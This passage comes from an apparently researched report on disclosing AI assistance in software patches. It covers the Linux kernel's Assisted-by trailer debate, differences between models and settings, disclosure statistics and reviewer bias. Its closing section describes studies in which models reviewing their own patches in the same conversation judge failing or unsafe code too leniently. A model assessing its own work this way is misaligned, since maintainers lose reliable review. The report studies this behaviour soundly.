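This fits his objection of a year earlier, that naming a tool doesn't show how anyone used it. The line leaves out the tool's name, but from these three words a reviewer can see that an AI helped choose the approach, write the code and write the tests that check it. A model version would show none of that. Ryabitsev did not ask Corbet to include the idea in the patch, since contributors could easily add it to their agents' standing instructions.

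By August, the development version of the Linux kernel documentation used the short form, `Assisted-by: LLM [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`. It still had slots for analysis tools, so a contributor following the format would record that sparse had checked the code but not which model had written it. Corbet's patch changed only the document, not the checking script. The check Levin had proposed in March would have produced a warning for the newly recommended line, because it has no colon after "LLM".

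### The end of the requirement

At the 2026 Maintainers Summit, the kernel's maintainers agreed to remove the requirement, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post. They still wanted to know how contributors had created their patches, and the suggestion was to put this information in the cover letter. Ryabitsev had suggested the same thing in July 2025, before there was a rule.

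Levin, who had written the original document, posted a patch to remove the requirement and the trailer's special handling in checkpatch. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that he considered the trailer largely ineffective, although about 10% of commits in the coming Linux 7.3 had one. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could not conclude anything from a missing trailer. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported the removal.

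Pinchart was still opposed. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), he accepted that some developers would always evade a disclosure rule, but thought the community should still state in writing what it expected and would accept. Torvalds replied that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular purposes. He suggested sarcastically that it might as well ban compilers and make developers prove their understanding by writing assembly code, the low-level instructions that compilers normally produce.

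Torvalds's reply is a good argument against banning tools, but requiring contributors to mention a tool doesn't ban it. He therefore answered only the part of Pinchart's message about what should be acceptable. Torvalds cared most about whether developers understood what they were doing, and an `Assisted-by` trailer is no evidence of that, whether or not it names a model.

On 15 October, Posch (2026) wrote in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the removal seemed certain to proceed. Linuxiac cautioned the next day that nobody had merged the patch yet. By 5 November, the attribution section was gone from the mainline kernel documentation. The instructions for AI assistants that fix bugs no longer mentioned the `Assisted-by` trailer, which the August version had told them to add. AI agents still may not add a Signed-off-by line, and the human submitter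 must still review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

The kernel project still expects some disclosure. In July, Pinchart pointed out that a separate document on generated content "still clearly requests contributors to disclose usage of code-generation tools", and Levin's patch would leave that document unchanged. If Ana submitted her patch to the kernel today, she would be expected to explain Claude's part in it. She could name Opus 5.5, but she wouldn't need a trailer.

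One of LPAR's two complaints about the outcome is that when somebody finds a serious defect, it will be hard to tell whether an LLM wrote the faulty code. This is true of the commit history, but cover letters remain in the mail archive. Cook had called searching the archive "doable" but very annoying, and Williams had suggested having an AI agent do it. The commit history was already a poor guide, because only about a tenth of commits had a trailer.

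The other complaint concerns the GPL, the licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share the source code. AI output cannot be copyrighted in the United States, so LPAR expects the licence to become unenforceable there once nobody can tell which parts people wrote. But even if every contributor had used the trailer, it would not have separated the human-written code from the rest, because it never marked which lines came from an AI.

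## Does knowing the exact model and settings help anyone?

The kernel developers argued mostly about how they might one day use a model's name. Those uses only make sense if models differ in which mistakes they make or how often they make them. Otherwise, the name would add nothing to a statement that AI was involved.

### Differences between models

The models that researchers have compared share most of their security weaknesses. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) lists the ten most frequent types of vulnerability in code from each of eight models. The eight lists contain only 11 types in total, so each list is missing just one of them. For *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers gave three models identical prompts for everyday automation scripts. Every script was vulnerable, and nine of the 17 classes of vulnerability appeared in code from all three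 models.

The frequencies vary more. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that hard-coded credentials, such as a password written into the program, were especially common in Java code from Llama models. They made up about 30% of the vulnerabilities in code from OpenCoder-8B and 24% in code from Llama 3.2 90B. But models from different vendors can have very similar frequencies. Path traversal and injection, in which a program trusts input that an attacker can control, made up 34% of the vulnerabilities for both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o.

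Two model versions from the same vendor can fail in different places. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) compared 90 attempts by coding agents to build the same web application from one specification. A human evaluator tested 14 features of each application and reported any failures to the agent so it could try to fix them. The application's Docker container (a package meant to run on any machine) worked at the first attempt in 5 of 26 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 18 of 24 with Opus 4.7. But the setup for running the application on a developer's own computer failed at first in 10 of the 24 runs with Opus 4.7, compared with one of the 26 with Opus 4.6.

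After repairs, the two versions' average scores were less than a point apart on a 42-point scale. These results come from a single application, so they aren't a general profile of either model, but they do show that the label "Claude" alone can hide a real difference between versions.

### Differences within one model

Mehta also changed the settings while keeping the model the same. With Opus 4.7, 5 of 18 runs passed every test on the first attempt at the High effort setting, and 16 of 18 did at xHigh, the next setting up. That difference is much bigger than the difference in average score between versions 4.6 and 4.7.

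Instructions also affected the results, in ways that would be hard to guess. Mehta added a paragraph that asked for a polished visual design but didn't cover how the program should work. With this paragraph, only one of six Opus 4.7 runs at xHigh effort passed everything at the first attempt. But with Opus 4.6, three of six runs with the paragraph were perfect, compared with one of 20 without it. These groups are small, and the differences may be partly luck. Still, someone who knew only that Opus 4.7 had written a patch at xHigh effort would not know whether to expect the 16-in-18 success rate or the one-in-six rate.

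Other experiments disagree about how much effort matters. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels on 100 coding tasks and found little effect on whether the solutions were correct. The remaining studies concern finding vulnerabilities rather than writing code:

- In *SWE-Test* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 had 60 trials at each of three levels. When it received feedback on its attempts, it succeeded in 25% of trials at low effort, 28% at medium and 38% at high. Without feedback, medium effort did worse than low (3% against 7%), and high reached 18%.
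- *SBVUL* (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from medium to xhigh effort on 49 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Recall rose from 60% to 76%, at 4.7 times the cost. More effort did not pay off for DeepSeek V4.1.
- *RustMizan* (2026) compared low and high effort for Claude Opus 5 on 95 vulnerable pieces of Rust code. Its score for locating the faulty lines changed by −0.2 points, with an uncertainty of about six points either way.

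An effort level is therefore hard to interpret without the model's name and the type of task. The levels also don't match across vendors. According to *SBVUL*, "high" on DeepSeek V4.1 corresponds to "medium" on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

Vendors can also change the settings without telling the contributor, or at least without the contributor noticing. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in the spring of 2026 that made Claude Code worse while the models' names stayed the same:

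1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because the program sometimes seemed to freeze. A notice in the product explained the change, and most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
2. On 26 March, it began deleting the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then happened at every turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
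3. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

A contributor who wrote `Assisted-by: Claude Code / Claude Opus 4.6` throughout that spring would have used at least three different configurations under one label. Recording the effort setting would have revealed only the first of the three changes. The effort setting also doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had "adaptive thinking", which let the model set the amount of reasoning for each task.

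### Deciding how closely to read a patch

A reviewer could use a disclosure to decide how thoroughly to check a patch, but knowing that AI wrote it seems to matter much more for that decision than knowing which AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners matching questions about pull requests written by humans and by AI. Most (64.9%) said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

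Rahman and colleagues also asked what affected that initial trust. For AI-written patches, 57.7% of reviewers chose the size of the change, 57.5% chose the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, and only 32.3% chose the reputation of the AI tool. The product name is presumably of some use to that last group, but the version or effort level would add little unless it had a reputation of its own.

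Respondents could also choose what they would most like to have before starting a review. For AI-written patches, the results were:

| Information | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Clear statement of intent and constraints | 47.7% |
| Minimal reproduction or a test written first | 37.7% |
| Summary of what AI generated and what a person edited | 35.6% |
| Statement that the contributor can explain and maintain the change | 33.9% |
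| Smaller patches in stages | 33.5% |

The survey options that Rahman and colleagues report do not include the model or its settings, so the survey does not measure how many people would have picked them. Respondents could also write in their own answers, and the 17 who did so about trust in AI-written patches tended to mention how much of the code AI had generated, whether the person understood it, and whether it suited the codebase.

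People's survey answers may not match what they do with a label. Rahman and colleagues summarise three experiments with mixed results. Tang and colleagues told some of 28 participants that an LLM had written the code, and those participants inspected and repaired it differently and performed somewhat better. Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers single code revisions labelled as human or AI work, and found that the label had no statistically supported effect on which ones they accepted. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, participants accepted patches labelled as machine-written slightly less often. All three experiments tested whether it helps to know that a machine wrote the code, but none compared one model's name with another's.

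Reviewers also have better clues than the exact model and settings. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 33,707 agent-written pull requests to predict which would attract the most reviews and comments. It relied mainly on features such as patch size and the files changed. Given one pull request from the fifth with the most reviews and comments and one from the rest, it ranked them correctly about 96% of the time. That fell to 83% in repositories left out of its training data. It still scored above 95% when tested on pull requests from an agent left out of its training data.

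The number of comments measures reviewers' work, not defects, and a small patch can contain a serious bug. A model's name doesn't solve that problem either. With Mehta's results, a maintainer could test the container first for a patch by Opus 4.6 and the local setup first for one by Opus 4.7, but testing both every time would be simpler. The results also came out in July 2026, a month after Pettus mentioned using Opus 4.8 for his PostgreSQL guide.

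Zahorodnii, the KDE reviewer who found `Assisted-by` useless, also said in *AI-generated contributions to Qt* that reviewers who read some patches less thoroughly because of who or what wrote them develop "a dangerous habit". Naming a model that reviewers consider reliable could encourage this habit.

### Tracing a fault after the merge

The case for stating the model's name is stronger after the patch is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human-written ones in the same repositories. When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the others. Since reviewers cannot easily pick out the bad patches in advance, they may want a way to find them later.

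In *AI-generated contributions to Qt*, Shawn Rutledge thought developers might later appreciate the version number in Claude's default co-author line when they recognised a "typical kind of mistake" that Opus 4.8 used to make. The name "Claude" alone would be too vague for this purpose.

A common objection to recording which model produced an output is that nobody can reproduce that output. When hughsie asked on a social network for kernel developers how to credit an AI reviewer in a commit, another developer, ebassi, asked for no such trailers at all. ebassi wrote that they don't help with reproducibility or history because "you cannot reproduce the results" even with access to the model as it was at the time.

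Knowing the exact model and settings does not reliably let someone reproduce a result. Mehta repeated identical configurations and got a perfect application in some runs and a broken one in others. Anthropic says its own staff could not at first reproduce the problems that users reported in the spring of 2026, which delayed the diagnosis of the deletion bug.

But a project can find the affected patches without reproducing them. If it learns of a fault in a model, it needs a list of the commits made with that model so that developers can inspect the code. Reproducing a patch is useful for working out what caused the fault, which is usually the vendor's job. Even ebassi allowed one exception, for a developer who has to go through the log in five years' time to find and revert AI-assisted commits.

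How well such a search works depends on how many contributors have used the label. Suppose a project has 10,000 commits. A model that later proves faulty wrote 1,000 of them, other models wrote 3,000, and people wrote the remaining 6,000. Contributors labelled 30% of the AI-written commits, whichever model they used, and every label is correct. A search of the history would then give these results:

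| | Labels name the model | Labels say only "LLM" |
|---|---|---|
| Commits found | 300 | 1,200 |
| Written by the faulty model | 300 (100%) | 300 (25%) |
| The faulty model's commits missed | 700 | 700 |
| Commits to check to be sure of covering all 1,000 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

Naming the model makes the quick search four times as efficient, because developers don't have to read 900 commits by other models, but the search still misses just as many affected commits. Anyone who has to find every affected commit must also read the 8,800 without a label, so the name saves only 9% of the work. Doubling the share of labelled commits to 60% would let the quick search find another 300 of the faulty model's commits, whether or not the labels name the model.

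Only some commits by a faulty model will contain the fault. If one in 20 does, 50 commits contain it, and about 15 of those are among the 300 labelled commits. Those 15 may be enough to show what the fault looks like. If it has a recognisable form, such as a call to a function without a check on its result, developers can search the whole program for that form and find the other 35 without any labels. The model's name would have helped them find the first examples quickly. If the fault has no such form, most instances of it will stay hidden.

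A fault in the settings is harder to trace. For the deletion bug in Claude Code, commit dates would narrow the search to commits made between 26 March and 10 April, and the trailers would narrow it to one agent and two models. But the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and trailers don't record idle time. Without the session logs, a project would have to treat all the agent's commits from those two weeks as suspect.

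Software may be able to fill in some missing labels. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents*, trained a classifier to identify which agent wrote a pull request, using 41 features of its commit messages, structure and code. It scored 97.2% on a measure that combines precision and recall. This would help a project that knew a particular agent was at fault. However, the classifier distinguishes between agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, and not between model versions within Claude Code. Some of the commit message and pull request features it uses could also disappear when a project squashes commits.

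### Answering legal questions

Different legal questions require different details. The model's name is irrelevant to the concern LPAR raises about enforcing the GPL, because enforcement depends on knowing which lines people wrote.

The model's name matters in the case that Corbet raised, a copyright ruling against a particular LLM. The project would want a list of that model's commits, but the search would miss the same 700 as in the example above. Finding 30% of the commits can be enough to learn what a bug looks like, but a project that had to remove all of the model's code would need to find every commit.

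Neither the model's name nor its settings would show whether code was copied. Rutledge pointed out in *AI-generated contributions to Qt* that AIs do not list the human sources that inspired their output. Somebody who suspects copying has to compare the code with the supposed original. The prompt might matter if the contributor had pasted in someone else's code, but the effort level is unlikely to matter to any of these questions.

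### Learning which tools work

Some projects collect model names to learn which models do good work, but counting how many of each model's patches get merged can be badly misleading. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) compared agent-written pull requests with and without a co-author trailer. Those with the trailer merged 55.6% of the time, and those without it 77.5%. But OpenAI's Codex had written about half of all the pull requests, used the trailer in only 1.2% of them, and had a high merge rate. When Codex was excluded, pull requests with the trailer had a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher than those without it.

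Merge rates also depend heavily on the project. Selvanayagam studied this in *Does the Agent Matter? Predicting Merge Outcomes of AI-Authored Pull Requests*, listed in the programme of the 2026 *Student Research Competition* at FSE, a software engineering conference. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb summarise the literature as showing that reviewers' intervention and the repository's context affect whether a pull request is merged more than the agent's identity alone does.

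Other studies support this. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), receiving at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging, probably because reviewers spend time on patches that look viable. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked only at patches meant to make programs faster. The best predictor of merging was how the repository had treated agents' earlier pull requests, and the content of the fix, its tests and its measurements did not distinguish merged patches from rejected ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 pull requests inspected by hand, concluded that merge counts do not separate an agent's ability from a project's way of working.

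In Dao and colleagues' data, projects merged 42.9% of Codex's pull requests within a minute of their creation, and 0.1% of Copilot's. Nobody can review much code in a minute, so the difference more likely comes from how people used the two agents than from the quality of the patches.

The agent still matters. After accounting for differences between repositories, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated a merge probability of 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked how soon someone modified over 200,000 pieces of code in 201 projects, and found that agents differed more from one another than agents as a group differed from humans. The agent's effect is hard to separate completely from the project's, because most repositories in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) had received pull requests from only one agent.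 All these studies compare agents, so they would not help a contributor choose between two versions of Claude.

A team that wants to know which model suits its code would probably learn more from a small experiment like Mehta's, which runs the same task several times and changes only one thing at a time. This requires knowing the exact model, effort and instructions, which the team sets itself. Most of Mehta's runs with the leading models cost between $1 and $8. The experiment also showed that giving Opus 4.7 a browser tool for testing its own work raised the median cost by 42% to 68% without making the application more reliable, which no collection of trailers would have shown.

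## Do contributors disclose, and what happens to those who do?

Most patches have no AI label. Corbet's figure of about 5% for the first test release of Linux 7.2 came from 706 commits with an `Assisted-by` trailer. LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window* gives a total of 13,412 commits, excluding merges, so the share was 5.3%.

Disclosure is no more common in scientific software. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, searched 11 quantum-computing projects and eight mainstream scientific Python projects. From January to September 2026, contributors disclosed AI use in 0.43% of pull requests in the median quantum project and 4.56% in the median mainstream project. The search excluded text from each project's pull request template, so that a question about AI left blank would not count as a disclosure. For commits, the medians were 0.57%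 and 1.54%, but that search covered only attribution lines such as trailers and would have missed a mention of Claude in an ordinary sentence of the commit message.

One person can account for most of a project's disclosures. In one of these projects, half of the commits from 2026 had a disclosure, but a single maintainer had written 1,107 of the 1,145 disclosing commits in the project's history. That project's rate mostly reflects the maintainer's habits and provides almost no information about other contributors.

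*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) reports a much higher figure, with AI use in 95.2% of 14,300 GitHub commits. But Kraishan found those commits by searching for words such as "copilot", "claude" and "ai generated", so the sample excludes commits that never mentioned AI. The more informative result is that only 29.5% of the commits explicitly credited an AI. That share rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% in late 2025.

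### Why the counts don't measure AI use

The share of patches with a label equals the share that involved AI, multiplied by the share of those that contributors disclosed. The kernel's 5% could mean that 10% of commits involved AI and contributors disclosed half of them, or that 50% involved AI and contributors disclosed a tenth. The trailers alone cannot show which is closer, because counting them gives only a minimum for AI involvement. In September 2026, TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* nonetheless described the trailer as the instrument the kernel had already built to settle such questions.

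Surveys don't show how many patches involved AI either. Of the 917 people who answered Li and colleagues' question about AI, 715 (78%) said they used it for quantum-computing tasks, but those tasks included reading research papers. The gap between the 78% and the 0.43% therefore doesn't show that nearly everyone was hiding their AI use, particularly since only three of the 11 quantum projects had a pull-request template with a question about it.

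Contributors also disclose AI use in code comments, which a search for trailers misses. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) analysed 35,361 code comments that explicitly mentioned AI. Some trailers are also removed before anyone can count them. Jakub Kicinski, who had called the kernel's trailers free advertising in 2025, wrote in July 2026 that he had added a rule to his Git scripts to strip them out. Patches that went through his networking tree could therefore have lost their trailers before reaching mainline.

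A count of trailers also doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI help. The samples in the message that Brauner quoted include translating a commit message and "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

### Careful and careless users

Kicinski had a more serious objection than advertising. He had found that inexperienced developers who simply trust an LLM's output tend not to add the trailer, because they are ashamed or want full credit. Their patches most need a warning. He concluded that "this correlation kills the utility of the tag".

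An invented example shows how the correlation affects the figures. Suppose a project receives 1,000 patches that involved AI, half from careful users and half from careless ones. Defects occur in 10% of the careful users' patches and 30% of the careless users'. Careful users disclose 60% of the time and careless users 10%. The project also receives 1,000 patches that people wrote without AI, and 12% of those have a defect.

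| Patches | Number | With a defect | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, labelled | 350 | 45 | 13% |
| AI, unlabelled | 650 | 155 | 24% |
| Human-written | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| Everything without a label | 1,650 | 275 | 17% |

Defects appear in 20% of all AI patches and 12% of human-written ones. To maintainers, though, AI patches look safer than the rest, because they can't tell which unlabelled patches involved AI. They can see only the first and last rows, where 13% of labelled patches and 17% of unlabelled patches have a defect. A reviewer who gives extra attention to labelled patches will therefore give it to the AI patches with fewer defects, and 155 of the 200 faulty AI patches won't receive it.

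The size of the gap depends on the invented defect rates, but labelled AI patches will look safer than unlabelled ones whenever careful users disclose more often and make fewer mistakes. If the two groups disclosed equally often, the defect rate would be 20% with or without a label.

Nobody in the kernel discussion had data on whether careless users disclose less. Brauner and Kicinski both had the impression that most people outside the core group don't bother to disclose. The project in which one maintainer wrote nearly all the disclosing commits fits that pattern, but it is a single case, and the count can't show how much AI use the other contributors left undisclosed. Pinchart noted that many contributors didn't know about the rule, and newcomers are the least likely to have read it, so shame need not be the explanation.

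Krzysztof Kozlowski, another kernel developer, went further than Kicinski. He expected all "LLM slop" (low-quality AI output) to arrive without a trailer, and a trailer on a reasonable patch gave him "unnecessary prejudice". He would trust or distrust the person regardless of the tool they used.

Lorenzo Stoakes replied that some information is better than none. He found the trailers useful when reviewing because they gave him an easy way to bring up LLM use. Without one, a maintainer who mentions an LLM may get an angry denial. Stoakes also hoped the trailers would provide at least some data on how often patches with and without LLM help cause bugs. The example above could make those statistics misleading, but a trailer can still start a useful conversation about a single patch.

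### The cost of disclosing

Vlastimil Babka thought the rule "penalizes those who disclose so obviously they won't". Kroah-Hartman wanted to know about LLM use so that he could review a patch accordingly, which is one of the main reasons for asking. But if reviewers do this, contributors who disclose get a stricter review than those who keep quiet about using an LLM. Reviewers would have less reason to ask for the label if it didn't affect the review.

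Developers of the programming language Haskell had a similar argument about an AI policy. One participant took it to mean that anyone who disclosed truthfully would face stricter review "because we distrust you". Another answered that contributors already mention code they have copied from elsewhere, as a courtesy and because some licences require it. Whether a patch needs extra scrutiny would depend on its scope and on who sent it. The policy would also bar reviewers from rejecting a patch merely because AI had generated it. This would give contributors some protection in return for disclosing, though not against a longer wait for review.

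Several experiments have tested whether people rate the same work differently when they learn that AI helped. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers rated identical Python code. When they believed the author had used AI, they rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) found no such penalty at Microsoft. In late 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each review, the researchers randomly chose whether the code's author was presented as a junior or a principal engineer, and whether the commit message said that the author had used AI. The AI label changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 on a standardised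 scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06). Authors presented as principal engineers scored 0.18 higher than those presented as juniors for identical code.

The two results may not conflict. According to Butler and colleagues, the penalty in the earlier experiment came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Those reviewers rated AI users nearly half a standard deviation lower, while reviewers who had adopted AI imposed practically no penalty. Only 41% of that company's engineers had adopted AI, whereas 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used it to generate code. If this explains the different results, the penalty should shrink as more reviewers use AI.

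There are two reasons for caution. The label was an ordinary part of the commit message, so some of the Microsoft engineers may have overlooked it, and the researchers did not check whether they had noticed it. The researchers also summarise thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people trusted someone less for disclosing AI use. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology, and it persisted even when the AI had only proofread. Even a contributor who used AI for something minor would therefore have a reason not to disclose it.

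A label can also make reviewers take longer without making them more thorough. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed Python code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool, showing the same passage with the label to some participants and without it to others. Participants looked at labelled passages for up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. Their eyes did not make the shorter jumps between resting points that would indicate more detailed reading. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not measure whether participants found them, so the extra time might still have helped.

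Studies of real patches give mixed results. In Kraishan's sample, commits that explicitly credited an AI received 23% more questions and 21% more comments, but the tone stayed neutral. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects merged AI-co-authored pull requests faster than human-written ones and with little feedback. When the contributor had not previously owned any of the code, about 80% of the AI-co-authored pull requests were merged without an explicit review. Neither study compared identical code, so easy patches or trusted contributors could explain either result. But together with the Microsoft experiment, they suggest that a label does not always make things harder for the contributor.

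### The cost of concealing

Pinchart replied to Babka that concealment carries risks too. Kernel development relies largely on trust, and maintainers who catch a contributor deceiving them are likely to demand more of later patches or reject them. He also thought that people who claim large productivity gains from LLMs could accept a slightly stricter review. Under the kernel's guide to submitting patches, failure to acknowledge the tool ["may impede the acceptance of your work"].

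Whether the threat works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that disclosing AI use delays a patch by two days on average, and that a contributor who conceals it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing 20 days to extra scrutiny of later patches. Concealment then loses one day on average, which is less than disclosure loses until the chance of being caught reaches 10%. Someone who plans to send only one patch has no later patches to delay. The threat is therefore strongest for regular contributors with a reputation to protect, who may already be the careful users.

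Kernel maintainers have found it hard to carry out such a threat. Babka noted that even many obvious signs of AI in a patch are not definite proof. Stoakes had told one contributor, on evidence he considered overwhelming, that they would have to rebuild trust. Others in the community disagreed, and a "very long and draining discussion" followed. Pinchart suggested a clear promise of community support for maintainers who push back against people who refuse to comply.

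A written rule may still raise the rate of disclosure. *Making AI visible, not vanished*, a study of GitHub repositories by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, found that projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion during review (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). This is an association, and the policies may not be the cause. A project may write a policy because it has started to receive many AI patches, and disclosures could then rise even if contributors were no more honest than before.

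A rule or a question on a form is clearly not enough by itself to get contributors to disclose AI use. All eight mainstream projects that Li and colleagues searched ask about AI in their pull-request templates, yet their median disclosure rate was below 5%. Maintainers in a related survey described spending time finding out how contributors had used AI, even when the patch was otherwise acceptable.

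### Labels that software adds

If an agent writes the trailer itself, the contributor doesn't have to know the rule or be willing to follow it. Levin had intended the kernel's document to let coding assistants "easily parse these instructions" and comply. Pinchart likewise said in July that if agents read the file, their output should contain the trailer.

Defaults seem to have a large effect on disclosure. Of the commits in Kraishan's sample that mentioned Claude, 80.5% explicitly credited it, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. Claude Code adds a co-author line by default, which probably explains much of the difference, so we can't infer from these figures that Claude's users are more honest.

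An automatic trailer could also reduce the selection problem, because it would stay in place unless contributors removed it. If 70% of both careful and careless users left it in place, labelled and unlabelled AI patches in the example would have the same defect rate. But people who want full credit can still delete it, and an agent's trailer won't appear on code that someone copies from a chatbot. Software can also add false labels, as VS Code did in April. Kicinski thought naming tools was becoming pointless anyway, since people now build private AI pipelines they never publish. He considered it "100 times more important" for contributors to explain in plain English how they found a bug, whether they had triggered it, and how it affects users.

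### Recognising AI work without a label

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the developers in Tang's experiment could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. Disclosure saves reviewers from guessing whether a model wrote the code, though it doesn't show whether the code is good.

Software can identify the agent more accurately when a pull request is already known to come from one. Ghaleb's classifier, trained on 33,580 pull requests by five agents, scored 97.2%. The most useful clue for Codex was its pattern of multi-line commit messages, and for Claude Code it was the frequency of conditional statements. *AgenTag* (2026) found that the code added little. A model given only the text of the pull request and commits scored 0.89, compared with 0.91 for one also given the code and other information. Description length was the most informative behavioural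 clue.

These results are less useful for catching concealment than the scores suggest. Ghaleb's classifier chose among five agents, so it never had to decide whether an AI had taken part. If the text identifies the agent, contributors can remove much of the evidence by writing their own descriptions. *AgenTag* also advises less confidence in its predictions for rare agents, especially in repositories or periods unlike its training data. Counts of agent-written pull requests that rely on known signatures, such as Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's, will miss pull requests whose contributors delete the signature.

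Even with a good detector, maintainers would falsely accuse some contributors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unlabelled patches involved AI, and that a detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 patches that involved AI and 45 that didn't, so a third of the contributors whom maintainers confronted would be innocent, and maintainers couldn't identify them by their denials.

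Jori Koolstra thinks maintainers should be free to ignore what they take to be slop without needing proof or having to defend the decision. He doesn't bother with first-time contributors' clean-up patches if they "reek" of AI. Stoakes agreed, and expected that newcomers would eventually start with no trust and have to build it up, which he admitted "sucks". Under that system, honest newcomers would be distrusted because other people hadn't disclosed their AI use, whether or not the newcomers had used AI themselves.

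## Why might a different model see what the first one missed?

Suppose Ana's patch has a defect. It restores files whose names contain a line feed, the usual line-break character, but it still fails on a carriage return, a less common one. Opus 5.5 wrote the patch, and Opus 5.5 then reviews it and reports no problems. There are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies:

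- The conversation that produced the patch may have influenced the review. It already contains a confident account of the bug that mentions only line feeds, and the model may have anchored on it, meaning that it kept to the earlier conclusion instead of checking again. A fresh session would remove this influence.
- The model may judge code more favourably when the code is its own. Ana could hide who wrote the patch, or remove stylistic clues such as the wording of comments.
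- Training may have left Opus 5.5 with a tendency to overlook carriage returns. A fresh session runs the same weights, so the gap would still be there. This is the only explanation that specifically calls for a different model.

In a cross-vendor review, the new model usually hasn't seen the conversation, didn't write the code and had different training. If it finds the defect, Ana can't tell which of these differences mattered, and a fresh session with Opus 5.5 might have found it too.

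### Reviewing in the same conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested whether models rate a patch more favorably when they judge it in the conversation where they wrote it. The study used bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues that come with tests, and selected ones that a weaker model had failed to solve so that wrong patches would be common. A model wrote a patch for each and rated how likely it was to be correct in the same response, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the user supplied the patch. The tests then showed which patches worked.

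When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model gave its rating in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89% when it rated the patch in the same response. Most of the change came from the model being too lenient on failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

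Khullar and colleagues also tested security reviews. They added code comments that appeared to come from a maintainer and encouraged the model to do something unsafe, then kept only the patches in which it had done so. In one setting, the reviewing model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own earlier work.

Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. When the researchers varied the stated author in a new conversation, a model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. This suggests that a trailer naming Opus 5.5 wouldn't make an Opus 5.5 reviewer much more lenient, although the experiment used direct statements about the author, not trailers.

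Giving the model more room to reason didn't consistently help either. Using a different model did help, since the leniency mostly disappeared when the researchers inserted one model's patch into a conversation as if another model had written it. A reviewer from another vendor could therefore avoid the problem even when it reads the old conversation. But starting a new conversation also removes the problem, so this isn't a reason to pay a second vendor.

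The models in this experiment wrote each patch in a single step. Khullar and colleagues didn't study longer sessions like Ana's, which included file searches and test runs. The effect could be larger in such sessions, because the model has committed to more decisions, or it could be smaller. A fresh session also has a drawback, since the reviewer won't have Ana's request or her reasons for rejecting an earlier fix unless she supplies them again.

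### Does a model favour its own code?

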